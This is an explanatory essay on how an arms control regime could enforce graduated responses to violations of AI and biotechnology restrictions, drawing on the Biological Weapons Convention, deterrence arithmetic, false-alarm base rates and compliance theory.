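# Graduated responses to violations of AI and biotechnology restrictions: how an arms control regime could enforce them

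## What is restricted today, and what happens when the rules are broken

A graduated response is a set of measures, arranged from mild to severe, that the parties to an agreement apply according to how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. In the mildest, one government asks another to explain something odd. Stronger measures deprive the violator of votes, supplies or technical help, then of trade and access to banks. The most severe is military force. Governments have built such arrangements, with mixed success, against chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have built very little against biological weapons. No treaty yet specifically restricts the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in dangerous biology, so anyone designing a graduated response for it has to work from an old treaty, a handful of proposals and the experience of related regimes.

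A response scale is the full ordered list of measures, with the trigger for each one, the rule for deciding on it and the condition that ends it. A violation, or non-compliance, is any failure to meet a binding obligation, whatever the motive. A state is in violation if it runs a secret weapons programme, but also if it neglects to pass a law it promised, or passes the law but has no officials to enforce it.

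### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's overview, it supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that 189 countries are bound by the convention.

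In Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents (such as bacteria and viruses) or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use those agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, or chemical copies of them. According to a United Nations legal note, toxins cannot reproduce, so they harm only the people exposed to them.

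The ban therefore depends on purpose. A vaccine laboratory may hold anthrax bacteria, but an army may not hold the same culture to fill bombs. The drafters also added the words "whatever their origin or method of production", so Article I covers a pathogen designed with a computer exactly as it covers a natural one.

The convention covers software less clearly. Article I lists agents and hardware, and a government that builds an AI model able to design a dangerous virus has acquired neither. It breaks the treaty once it uses the model to develop a weapon, but Article I does not mention research, so lawyers could disagree about when development begins. A design made on a computer for a weapons programme might already count, or there might be no agent until a laboratory makes one. The convention has no court or agency of its own to settle the question.

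Article IV requires each party to take whatever measures are needed, under its own constitution, to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere under its control. Article V requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise over the convention. Article VI allows a party that suspects a breach to lodge a complaint, with evidence, at the UN Security Council, and requires all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

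The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so nobody has a standing right to visit a suspicious site, and it sets no penalty for a breach. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force under the UN Charter, but any of its five permanent members can veto that. Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and it did not lead to an investigation. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT).

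*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the BWC in practice "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". This is a fair description of its enforcement, but it somewhat understates the treaty's legal force, since the obligations are binding. A state that breaks them faces whatever response other governments choose at the time, and that response is not set out in advance.

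The parties know this, and a working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, and it is due to report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer on a body to review new science and technology but remained far apart on transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful uses, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers.

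### What AI adds to the danger

Two kinds of AI system raise different concerns. General chatbots learn from large amounts of text and answer questions on almost any subject, including laboratory work. The concern is that they could give untrained people some of the knowledge that trained people have. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules or organisms. They are of little use to beginners but could help specialists produce designs not found in nature.

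The best kind of evidence on chatbots is a trial in which untrained people do real bench work with and without AI help. The research group Active Site ran a laboratory study of novices in 2025, and the chatbots did not help them as much as many had feared. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts to find out why. Their main finding, according to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security News Wire, was that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice.

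That result is less comforting than it first looks, because developers can reduce the wrong advice that chatbots give. Such failures are usually explained by tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that people can learn only at the bench and not from text. Better chatbots would make little difference if that were the whole barrier. The trial also tested systems from 2025, which several newer generations have since replaced, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

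Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models have already changed the balance between attack and defence in computer security, and he believes that biological risks may soon follow. His view deserves attention because he sees his company's own test results, but outside confirmation would be useful because he also sells the product and has a stake in how governments regulate it.

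There is at least one clear demonstration of what biological AI models can do. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that US researchers used AI to design new viruses in August 2026. These viruses attack only bacteria such as *E. coli*, and the purpose was benign. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US expert panel, goes further in a paper listed by Homeland Security News Wire. It says AI can already design novel biological threats, and could perhaps design agents that defeat current methods of attribution, which establish who is responsible for an act.

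Lewis himself is not very alarmed. He argues that AI makes it easier to design a sophisticated weapon, but that biological weapons remain unpredictable and hard to deploy, and may infect the attacker. In support, he wrongly claims that nobody has ever used one outside a salad bar and a subway car. Someone mailed anthrax in the United States in 2001, and Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. The deterrent he describes also works better on governments, which have armies and populations to lose, than on a small group that does not care whom it infects. But he is right that turning a design into a weapon takes much more work, and that AI makes only part of that work easier.

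Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before anyone makes the material. A sequence in a file cannot infect anyone unless a machine first turns it into genetic material, and many laboratories buy that service from specialist firms. A firm can check an order without knowing which AI system, if any, produced the design, so screening relies on DNA suppliers to behave well rather than on every AI developer in the world. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but customers can order from suppliers in other countries, which is the main argument for including screening in an international agreement.

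### Who has asked for an agreement, and who doubts it

The first call from the head of a major government came in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". Verification means collecting and judging information to establish whether a party keeps its obligations. The call was unexpected because American governments had resisted binding verification of the BWC for decades. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw it as more of a political opening than a technical plan. Russia called the proposal "brilliant". By December 2025 Fluegel could find no further action by the US government.

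A year later, on 23 September 2026, the request came from industry, when Amodei spoke by video to the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he also asked for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

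The United States immediately rejected the larger idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that it and similar bodies should be sharing best practices to build up each country's own capacity, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", The Indian Express reported. The day before, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more receptive but less specific. He called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not address the proposed ban in his reported remarks.

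The American position may be a retreat from the promise of 2025, but the two are compatible. Using American technology to enforce an existing weapons ban is different from creating an authority over AI companies. A proposal that stays close to enforcing the ban has a better chance in Washington than one that resembles such an authority.

Lewis, writing three weeks before the Council met, thought that calls for an AI-bioweapons agreement were detached from reality. He argued that leaders must first share a perception of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must also agree that the threat needs joint action, and he saw China and Russia as unwilling to talk seriously. Finally, the talks must involve few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. In his view, this ruled out starting at the UN. He added that an agreement without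 China would be worth little, but that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. In earlier talks on conventional arms, he said, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis also objects that the equipment that makes a medicine can make a weapon, and Fluegel reports the same objection among BWC experts. Earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. Some specialists now think that true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot tell legitimate research from a covert programme by looking at the machines. Lewis cites the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan as a warning. The US relied on satellite images and soil samples. Lewis describes the plant as a suspected biological weapons site, though US officials at the time alleged that it was linked to a chemical precursor of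 nerve gas. Either way, a government used one of the most severe responses available on evidence that did not hold up.

Part of Lewis's case is already out of date. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. By the end of that month, both governments had announced a standing dialogue and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) presents both announcements, which match closely except for the American insistence on the name "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. His list, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed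 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not include biological weapons.

Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails are or when the two sides will negotiate them. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the same summit, Trump repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"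 of AI.

The two governments that matter most are now talking, which Lewis did not expect, but they have made no binding commitments on biology, as he predicted. The lack of commitments matters more for a graduated response, because a violation is a failure to meet a binding obligation. When there is only an oral understanding that one side described on television, other states have no agreed text against which to judge conduct, so there are no defined violations to which a scale of responses could apply.

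### Four model obligations

Lewis suggests asking what needs to be added to existing agreements such as the BWC. The four obligations in the table are one possible answer. No government has proposed them as a package, and they are included only as an illustration, to give a response scale definite rules to enforce.

| Model obligation (illustrative) | Nearest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
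| No AI-aided weapons work: no state uses AI to develop biological weapons, or lets anyone under its control do so | BWC Articles I and IV | An agreed point at which design on a computer becomes development |
| Mandatory synthesis screening: every supplier of custom DNA or RNA checks orders and customers | The general duty of prevention in BWC Article IV; national rules in some countries | Any treaty that names screening or sets a common standard |
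| Tested safeguards on AI models with dangerous biological capabilities | No worldwide treaty; some national and regional law | A shared definition of a dangerous capability, and a shared test |
| Declarations and incident reports: states declare relevant facilities and models, and report serious incidents | Voluntary annual reports under the BWC; the US-China incident channel | A binding duty that covers AI and biology and applies to more than two states |

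Only the ban on AI-aided weapons work largely repeats existing law. A treaty containing just that ban would clarify the BWC but leave it as hard to enforce as before. This is a weakness in the narrow agreement that Amodei offered as a starting point, and it probably explains why he also asked for testing, verification and incident reporting. Those requests roughly match the model obligations on safeguards and declarations. Press reports of his requests do not mention synthesis screening, although it is the control that depends least on AI companies.

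The safeguards obligation is currently the vaguest of the four. Amodei's essay, which is mainly about American law, describes rules that could make it more specific. Developers would have to submit models above a set threshold of computing power to a qualified third party, which would test them for four areas of risk, including biological weapons. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly. Putting these rules in a treaty would raise the problem Lewis sees in thresholds, since each side would look for a number that covers the other's models.

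Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. An inspector can ask a DNA supplier for its screening records, or a ministry for the declaration it failed to file. The most serious violation on the list, pursuing a forbidden purpose, is the hardest to establish because it leaves no such records. A response scale that required proof of a weapons programme before its first step would therefore seldom be used.

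### Violations by states and violations by companies

Treaties bind states, so a company that sells unscreened DNA or publishes an AI model without safeguards does not violate the BWC, and would not violate a treaty containing the four model obligations. It may be breaking the law of the country where it operates, which that country's regulators and courts enforce. The same is true of a person who tries to make a toxin at home with a chatbot's help. Under the law of state responsibility, a government is normally responsible for what private people do only if it directs or controls them. It is also responsible for its own failures to act, and Article IV of the BWC makes prevention one of its duties.

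Suppose a firm ships a dangerous sequence to a customer it never checked. If its government requires screening, discovers the lapse and prosecutes, the firm has committed an offence but the state has met its obligation. If the government never passed a screening law, the state is in violation, perhaps only because it lacks lawyers and inspectors, and the sensible first response may be to provide them. If the defence ministry told the firm to skip the check, the state has deliberately violated the screening obligation and may well have breached Article I. The shipment looks the same to an outsider in all three cases, so an outsider needs to know what the government knew, ordered and did afterwards before choosing a response.

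## Why penalties are graduated: incentives, mistakes and repeated dealings

A government that knows exactly who did what still has to respond, and a state thinking of cheating will have considered that response in advance. Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about detection. In *After Detection* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what would happen after a violation was detected. He argued that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". His earlier memorandum for the research institute RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), examined how likely a violator is to ignore the risk of detection unless it fears consequences larger than its gains.

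Iklé doubted that those consequences would follow. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) found that most of his concerns still applied forty years later. The injured country may not want to risk its other policies over a violation that has already happened. The public around the world forgets quickly. Iklé also thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, who are the greater worry.

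### The deterrence condition

Iklé's argument fits into one line. Let G be what the violator gains, d the probability that others detect the violation, a the probability that they then agree on a response, and S the cost of that response to the violator. A state that weighs only these things complies if

G < d × a × S

For example, if G is 10, d is 0.5 and a is 0.4, the violator has a one in five chance of being penalized, so the penalty S must exceed 50, five times the gain, to deter the violation. If the only possible response requires Security Council approval and a veto reduces a to zero, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

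The same line explains Iklé's distinction between two military responses. A "restorative" response puts the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, for instance by resuming the tests it had given up. At best it cancels the violator's gain, so S equals G. The expected penalty is then d × a × G, which is smaller than G unless detection and response are both certain. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response has to leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, and the injured side must usually accept some loss itself to do this.

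Harsher penalties may not make up for poor detection, because other governments have trade, alliances and their own companies to protect and are less likely to agree to them. Suppose a penalty of 100 has a 10% chance of being agreed, while a penalty of 30 has an 80% chance. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected penalty is 5 for the harsher option and 12 for the milder one, so only the milder one deters a violator who stands to gain 10.

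Roberts gives two reasons why agreement is hard to reach. Many parties to a worldwide treaty are in no danger from a particular cheat. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Governments also distrust the accuser. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and allied forces of waging chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade its own allies, many of whom concluded that Washington could not get its evidence right. Roberts adds that disputing the evidence is a convenient way to avoid imposing penalties.

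Detection is no easier. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the harder it is for an outsider to distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, the more intelligence or access the parties to a treaty need to monitor each other. Biology is close to the worst case, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can contain the same equipment. Both probabilities are therefore likely to be low for secret weapons work, and deterring it by threat alone may require a larger penalty than governments would agree to impose.

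### Why small violations need small penalties

The economist George Stigler gave the classic argument for graduated penalties in his 1970 article *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Such a law lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages someone from moving from a small offence to a large one.

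Suppose a small violation gains a state 2 and a large one gains it 10, and each has a one-in-five chance of being punished. If the penalty for either is 60, the expected penalty is 12, which exceeds both gains, so a calculating state commits neither violation. But a state may already be guilty of the small violation, perhaps because it never had the staff to comply. Going on to commit the large one would then gain it another 8 without raising its expected penalty. To deter that, the penalty for the large violation must exceed the penalty for the small one by more than 40, because a fifth of the difference has to outweigh the extra gain of 8. The small penalty must itself exceed 10 to deter small violations. So if governments will never impose more than 60, the penalty for a small violation should be between 10 and 20.

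The numbers behind the range are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. If the worst penalty is limited, all the others must be too. This matters for biology because the states most likely to miss a filing deadline or lack a screening law are poor ones with no weapons ambitions, and a regime that imposes its harshest penalties on them for these lapses has nothing further to threaten them with.

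*Compliance and Enforcement*, a course unit from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025), points out that a violation does not automatically weaken a norm. It can even confirm the norm if others condemn it or the violator feels obliged to deny it. Norms erode when repeated violations draw no reaction, so a small penalty is much better than none.

### Most alarms are false when violators are rare

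An accused state may well be innocent, though we have assumed guilt so far. The chance of innocence is higher than intuition suggests.

Suppose a treaty has 190 parties, two of which are secretly violating it. Its monitoring system flags a violator 80% of the time and an innocent state 5% of the time. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two violators and 9.4 of the 188 innocent states, so fewer than two of the eleven flagged states will be guilty. This base-rate problem arises when violators are rare, because even a small error rate among the many innocent states can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

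A second check of the same quality, applied only to flagged states, changes the picture a great deal.

| Independent checks failed | Violators flagged | Innocent states flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.60 | 9.40 | 15% |
| Two | 1.28 | 0.47 | 73% |
| Three | 1.02 | 0.02 | 98% |

If the parties imposed sanctions after the first flag, about six in seven sanctioned states would be innocent. An innocent government can answer a request for clarification at that stage with a few days of paperwork, and its answer can form part of the second check. Graduated responses let the parties act early on weak evidence and reserve the damaging measures for cases where the evidence has held up under several checks.

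Each extra check lets some violators through, so the chance of catching a given violator falls from 80% with one check to 64% with two and 51% with three. The checks must also be independent. If two intelligence services rely on the same defector or the same satellite photograph, the second service's agreement increases confidence but provides no new information. The American strike on the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant shows the danger of moving straight from suspicion to force.

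False alarms also weaken deterrence. If f is the chance of a false alarm against a state that complies, that state still risks punishment, and the condition becomes G < (d − f) × a × S. With the earlier numbers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the penalty needed rises modestly, from 50 to about 56. But if false alarms were so common that f equalled d, a state would face the same risk of punishment whether or not it complied, and no penalty could deter it.

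### How long a punishment must last

States deal with one another for decades, so the penalty is often a period of lost cooperation. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier actions. A discount factor expresses how much a player cares about the future. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a loss next year counts for 90% of the same loss today, and a loss in two years counts for 81%.

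Suppose that cheating brings a one-off gain of 3, that the others respond by withdrawing benefits worth 2 in each later period, and that the violator values benefits in each period at 0.9 times those in the period before. Over one period of punishment the violator loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is less than the gain from cheating. A second period raises the loss to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is enough to deter it. If the others detect and punish only half of all violations, the punishment must last four periods to deter cheating.

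Making a punishment longer cannot deter every violation. In this example, even an endless punishment imposes a loss of only 18 in today's terms, so it cannot deter a violation that gains 20. If a ruler's discount factor is below 0.6, because he expects to lose power or face a war soon, the loss is less than 3. Nothing the other parties do later will deter him, so they have to rely on making the violation harder to carry out.

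In many models of repeated dealings, states punish a violation by ceasing to comply themselves. If one country raises its tariffs, the other raises its own. That works badly for biological weapons, since few governments would answer a secret anthrax programme by starting one, and doing so would endanger countries that had kept the rules. The penalty has to be the loss of some other benefit, such as technical help, supplies or trade. Other states also have to restore that benefit when the violator returns to compliance, because a punishment with no end gives a state that has already cheated no reason to stop.

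### Whether most violations are deliberate

The argument so far assumes that states weigh what they would gain or lose by cheating. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, thought that this assumption leads reformers to the wrong remedies. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states usually comply, and that those that fail to often do so for reasons other than a decision to cheat. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the officials or money to carry it out, or social or economic conditions may change faster than policy can.

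They say nobody could prove that states generally comply, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead offer reasons to expect compliance. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Officials have too little time to recalculate costs and benefits constantly, so they follow the established rule unless something important has changed, and anyone in the bureaucracy who proposes an outright breach has to do a lot of persuading. Sanctions, by contrast, they call "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

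Scholars call this the managerial school, because it treats a violation as a problem to manage with consultation, technical assistance and greater openness. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a high chance of detection can deter by itself, since it shrinks the gain from cheating. This makes some sense for biological weapons, where an attacker loses much of the advantage if the victim knows which agent to prepare for.

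Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answer that good compliance figures may only show that states sign easy treaties. They compare this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, finds that it plays no more wrong notes in concert, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the orchestra is now playing easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler.

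She should have measured difficulty. The equivalent for treaties is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. They conclude that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, and that the penalty must match what the cheat gained, regardless of fairness or the harm the victim suffered.

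Their historical evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They find that many celebrated treaties required little of the countries that signed them. SALT II, a US-Soviet nuclear agreement of 1979, let the number of weapons grow by 50 to 70%. World trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, just as enforcement became more automatic. An accused country had been able to block a ruling against itself, but under the new rules only a unanimous vote could stop one. This fits their theory, although greater trust between governments might by itself explain both changes. The new system has also proved fragile. The United States later blocked appointments to its appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

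The American-Soviet treaties of 1987 and 1991 eliminated one class of missiles and cut long-range nuclear forces. They are a difficult case for Downs and colleagues because the cuts were deep and the treaties contained no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have built without the treaties. Drawing on their work, the political scientist Xinyuan Dai adds that some US-Soviet agreements without enforcement clauses rested partly on an expectation that dramatic cheating would bring punishment anyway.

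The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, allows the most direct comparison of the two schools because it produced both kinds of violation. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke the treaty systematically and often secretly, which a lack of administrative capacity cannot explain. But they also list two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy justified the difference with a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. That looks much more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

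Neither school is therefore a sufficient guide for AI and biology. Depth also varies from one party to the next. A ban on AI-aided weapons work requires no change from a country that wants no such weapons, but a great deal from one that has a secret programme. Mandatory DNA screening is easy for a state that already requires it and hard for one with no regulator. A sensible response starts with the managers' tools, because most cases will call for them, and keeps the enforcers' tools available for states that refuse help or keep cheating after receiving it. Existing regimes are supposed to work this way too. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) describe tools ranging from assistance to referral to the Security Council. They find that outright violations are rare but deeply corrosive.

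### Evidence from villages and regulators

Two bodies of research outside arms control support starting with mild penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed features these communities had in common. One was graduated sanctions, meaning that penalties depended on how serious and how frequent the offence was. In some Japanese villages, a patrol that caught someone gathering from the common land out of season might demand only some cash and saké. A persistent offender risked ostracism and eventually banishment.

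Ostrom's explanation fits the mathematics above. People keep a rule if they believe that others are keeping it too. A small penalty shows that someone is watching, and it does not drive out a neighbour who made a mistake or had a bad year. But she chose to study resources within a single country, shared by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on them and could usually see who was taking too much. States cannot observe foreign laboratories so easily, and a large power does not depend on its neighbours' goodwill as a villager does. Her cases also show that graduated sanctions go together with lasting cooperation, but not that they cause it.

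*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) proposed an enforcement pyramid for companies. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. It spends most of its time at the base and moves back down when the firm cooperates. The penalties at the top still matter because a firm takes advice more seriously from an official who could close it.

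They drew largely on business regulation, including Braithwaite's research on coal mine safety. There, one agency had legal power over the firm, could send inspectors, and could move from one level of the pyramid to the next without approval from the firm's allies. The pyramid therefore suits a national authority that licenses DNA suppliers or AI developers fairly well. It suits relations between states less well, because no authority can shut down a state the way a regulator can close a firm by revoking its licence. If everyone knows that the severest penalty is unavailable, persuasion at the base of the pyramid becomes somewhat less effective.

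### Two opposite claims about AI agreements

Some writers on AI think enforcement would be nearly unnecessary, and others think it would be hopeless. Both arguments depend on the quantities already described.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the optimistic side. They argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at almost every mental task, risks war, loss of control over the system and the end of democracy at home. They conclude that no rational state would want to race if others held back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (On the usual reading, their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes clear what they meant.) They call this a trust dilemma, because each side races only out of fear that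 the other will. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will too. Even very imperfect verification could give it that much confidence, and Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of conflict to be "enforcement enough".

This conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, cheating is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting the rival is not enough to prevent cheating. Most governments seem to regard biological weapons as useless or dangerous to their owner and have no wish to cheat. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining the BWC, so its leaders evidently valued a hidden arsenal more than mutual restraint. Countries that share a danger may still screen DNA orders too little, because each benefits from the others' checks and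 saves money by checking less itself.

Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses look the same, but they suggest separate agreements for systems able to develop new biological weapons. They do not extend their claim to biology, so it is a stretch to cite their argument as a reason to leave penalties out of a biological agreement.

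Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take the pessimistic side. In the United States and allied countries, they argue, courts and domestic law make governments keep their treaties. China's ruling party would make sure that China did not. A treaty would therefore slow down only the honest side. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and recommend denying China advanced chips and other inputs instead. (They also disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the middle section of the article, which covers the current state of AI.)

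Detection is likely to be uneven. A free press, independent courts and employees who can complain in public all make violations more likely to be exposed, and a one-party state has fewer of these. But openness does not ensure compliance. Among the typical breaches of the old trade rules, Downs and colleagues list European oilseed subsidies, American sugar quotas, Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports, and Canadian restrictions on fish exports. All came from democracies under pressure from their own industries. Biotechnology companies could apply similar pressure over the cost of screening.

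The Versailles example also counts against the authors' conclusion. By their own account, other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to respond. That failure to agree on a penalty is a good reason to settle the response before a violation occurs, but a weaker reason to have no treaty. The authors' case is strongest against limits on AI development as a whole, where a state that complies gives up economic and military power. The United States would give up much less under a rule against AI-aided biological weapons, because it renounced biological weapons decades ago and is already bound by the BWC.

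### When the harm cannot be undone

Most penalties are designed for violations that can be reversed. The violator can scrap the extra warships, lower the tariff or readmit the inspectors, and the other states can then lift their sanctions. Some of the worst outcomes of violating AI and biotechnology restrictions can't be reversed. For example, once a pathogen that spreads between people has escaped, it keeps spreading even if the government responsible returns to compliance.

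Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Dodge and Hochberg report that American and Chinese technology firms built it into their services within days to weeks. An order to delete the original file would not have removed the copies. If a later release included dangerous biological abilities, a government could punish the developer, which might deter other developers, but it could not recall the model.

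Once a violation has caused irreversible harm, a restorative response is impossible and punishment comes too late for the people harmed. Deterrence by the final penalty is also weakest for such violations, because the gain may be large and the chances of detection and of agreement on a penalty may be low. It is better to enforce earlier obligations. Before a state or company can do something irreversible, it has usually had to skip a more routine step, such as declaring a facility, testing a model's safeguards or checking a customer. If it breaches three such obligations and each breach has an independent 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is about 66%.

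Smaller penalties can also deter early violations. Failing to file a declaration might gain a state 1, and it is easy to notice and agree about. If the probability of detection is 0.8 and that of agreement is 0.9, any penalty above 1.4 is enough, compared with more than 50 in the first example. The parties should base that penalty on what the state saves through neglect rather than on the worst epidemic that might follow, or they will lose marginal deterrence and ruin innocent states over clerical errors. They can raise the penalty for repeated violations, because a second refusal to test a model is more worrying than the first.

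This approach may miss a few people working in secret, who have no licence to lose, answer to no ministry, and may commit none of the earlier violations that a treaty body could detect. Deterring them falls mainly to police and to suppliers who check their customers. For governments and the companies they regulate, the timing of penalties matters most. A penalty for skipping a safeguard test has to take effect while the model's weights are still on the developer's own computers.

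## Establishing that a violation took place

Before anyone can penalize a developer for skipping a safeguard test, someone has to show that it skipped one. This fact-finding has six stages. It begins with suspicion, perhaps prompted by a satellite image, a defector or a cluster of unusual illnesses. A government then requests clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government moves to consultation, either privately or in front of the other parties. The last three stages are an investigation to gather evidence at the source, a finding on whether a breach occurred, and attribution of the breach to whoever was responsible.

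Biological cases have nearly always stalled before a finding, and even a finding can leave open who was responsible. In November 2026 Britain told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the CWC forbids. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, OPCW staff had confirmed that the methods used in a Ukrainian national report met OPCW standards. Britain still had to ask the organisation to identify those responsible.

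### Three routes to an investigation

Article V of the BWC requires parties to consult one another, and review conferences in 1986 and 1991 set out a procedure for doing so. Any party may ask for a formal consultative meeting, which the treaty's three depositary governments (Britain, Russia and the United States) convene within 60 days. The meeting can draw on technical experts but cannot order anyone to open a laboratory. In practice the parties reach conclusions by consensus, so an accused state can block a finding against itself.

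A government that complains to the Security Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention is supposed to include "all possible evidence", but it often needs an investigation to get that evidence. The Council can start an investigation only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it.

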